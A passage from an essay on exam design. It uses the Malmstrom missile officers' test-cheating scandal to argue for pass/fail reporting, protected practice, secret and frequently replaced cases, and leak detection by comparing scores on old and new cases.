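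His claim is plausible. If the questions are independent, an officer who knows the answer to 98% of them will pass a 30-question test more than 99% of the time. But she will get a perfect score only 55% of the time, and perfect scores on all three tests in a month 16% of the time, so commanders who demanded perfect scores made honest, competent officers look like failures.

Investigators confirmed misconduct by 79 officers at a base with roughly 200 missile officers. The breakdown in Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* implies that 67 of them had received answers or other test information. Some had cheated once and others many times, and five had only known about it. The Air Force removed nine commanders, none of whom had taken part in the cheating. The investigation report, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed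 leadership*, blamed leaders for sending "conflicting messages" about integrity and test performance.

Officials questioned crews at the other missile bases and found no evidence of cheating. But they described no phone search like the one that exposed the ring at Malmstrom, so the finding is only moderately reassuring.

The Air Force decided to record only whether officers passed. It also planned to evaluate them on a 17-month cycle that included a simulator and observation at work. An operator exam should likewise report only a pass or fail to employers, while the examining body keeps the detailed scores to check its cases. The same caution applies to planted errors at work, because reviewers will soon start warning each other about them if a company pays bonuses for perfect catch rates.

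Training needs some protection from scoring too. The missile officers' simulator sessions had turned into evaluations, and fear of failure kept officers from identifying and working on their weaknesses. A complaint reviewer should be able to practise with difficult cases, and miss some, without her manager seeing the results.

Scenarios may leak even more easily than written answers. "Brown plug, make it urgent" is enough to give away the critical task in the complaint exam. The Air Force considered giving officers a file of important questions in advance, as it does for aircrews. Sharing questions in advance works for tests of knowledge, so an examining body could publish the company's rule on heat damage and the kinds of error that may appear. But it has to keep the cases secret and replace them often, because a case can't test whether reviewers can find an error if they already know where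 it is.

The cheating lasted about two years, and the Air Force discovered it by accident. An examining body can look for leaks by mixing new cases with old ones of similar difficulty. If candidates' scores keep rising on the old cases but not on the new ones, they have probably seen the old ones before. Airports could use the same comparison to find out whether their screeners are improving or only becoming familiar with the test images.
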